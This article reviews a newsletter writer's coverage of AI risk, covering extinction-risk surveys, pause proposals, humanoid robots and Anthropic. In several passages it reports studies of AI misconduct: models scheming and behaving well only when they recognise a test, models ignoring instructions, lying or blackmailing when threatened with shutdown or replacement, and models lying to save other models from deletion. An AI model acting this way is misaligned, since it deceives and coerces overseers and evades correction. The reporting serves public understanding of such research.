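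The notes contain no reply from LeCun or any other sceptic, but later that year Jestin published an eight-minute episode on why LeCun considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) a bogus concept. In the newsletters and episode notes cited here, Jestin does not give his own probability of catastrophe or say whether he would support a pause, a ban or some other policy. Only one of the five episodes he published between April and July 2025 was about extinction. The others covered war and AI, the decline of human intelligence over 10,000 years, Mars, and humanoid robots.

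### Where the survey figures come from

Jestin had already used the claim about half of researchers in the pause-letter issue, where he described a 2022 survey of "over 700" academics and researchers. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey. It wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Not everyone was asked every question, and only about 160 people answered the one behind the claim, which asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 10 per cent. The median answer to a similar question that did not mention control was 5 per cent.

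The "half" amounted to about 80 people. A larger survey from late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, gave a similar result: between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, which puts "half" at the top of the range. In both surveys, most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been either more worried or less worried than the rest.

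In the pause-letter issue, Jestin also wrote that 36 per cent of researchers believed AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". He credited this to a survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, but Stanford had only reported the survey in its annual AI Index. Julian Michael and colleagues had carried it out in 2022 among 480 researchers in natural language processing, one branch of AI. The 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, which is a much weaker view than expecting one.

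### Deception, robots and an unlikely investment

In the autumn 2025 issue that dealt with jobs, Jestin also reported on OpenAI's attempt to train its models not to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. He reproduced a headline saying that OpenAI had instead taught the AI to deceive users "while covering its tracks". One model, given a memo saying that the company would withhold any system that did too well on a test, concluded that the memo was a trap and probably part of an alignment test. The headline goes too far, because although OpenAI had warned that such training could produce more careful scheming, it found that the training made covert behaviour much rarer. However, the models had also become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have been good behaviour put on for the test.

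Further down, Jestin quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, without comment. Huang disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. In November, Jestin reported in *The AI bubble* that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and that Huang now said he had long admired Amodei's work. Jestin's comment was "Allez comprendre" ("go figure").

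His firmest opinion that autumn was about Neo, a humanoid home robot that the company 1X was selling for $20,000. He was "très sceptique", citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks humanoids will not learn to use their hands well for a long time. He mainly doubted that the robot would be useful. But he told readers to watch out when researchers found that an attacker could take over one robot made by the Chinese firm Unitree and have it infect others nearby by radio.

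Jestin has less patience with the idea that AI systems might have interests of their own. In November 2025 he asked "Sont-ils perchés ?" ("Are they off with the fairies?") about Anthropic, which had promised to interview its models before retiring them and to record their preferences. In the same issue he relayed, without mockery, findings from the research group Palisade that AI models threatened with shutdown might ignore instructions, lie or resort to blackmail. He didn't connect the two items, though Anthropic had made its promise partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in similar ways in tests when they faced replacement. A few weeks later, in *How a professor fought AI with AI*, he again asked "Sont-ils perchés ?", this time about a passage on Claude's wellbeing in the constitution that Anthropic had written for it.

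### The issues of 2026

Much of what Jestin has written about AI safety in 2026 is available only to paying subscribers. Free readers saw only the titles of his summaries of Amodei's long essay on the risks of powerful AI, of research on models that lie and cheat to save other models from deletion, and of an argument that human control over AI weapons is an illusion. The free items are brief. In spring he reported that Anthropic had warned American officials that its upcoming model, Mythos, could carry out large-scale cyberattacks. He also wrote "Scary!" above a study in which chatbots failed on more than 80 per cent of medical cases with ambiguous symptoms.

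The most recent issue cited here, *First synthetic cell, IA déchiffre papyrus carbonisé et déniche footballeurs*, dates from about July. In it, Jestin quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick as saying that AI is often better than doctors at diagnosis. Jestin didn't mention the study that had alarmed him in spring. He also reported Hassabis's forecast that AGI could arrive within four years, and Anthropic's explanation that an earlier Claude model had tried blackmail in a test because it had learned from internet texts that portray AI as evil and bent on survival. On jobs, he cited a University of Chicago survey in which only 11 per cent of leading economists expected AI to raise unemployment substantially in rich countries over the next decade.

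The idea of a pause also returned in that issue, in a summary for subscribers titled "Anthropic Urges Global Pause in AI Development". The title refers to a post of 4 June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Claude now produced more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and that AI was heading towards designing and training its own successors. Fortune also described the post as a call for an industry-wide pause, but the passage quoted by Scientific American is milder. In it, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. The 2023 letter, by comparison, had asked the labs to stop immediately.
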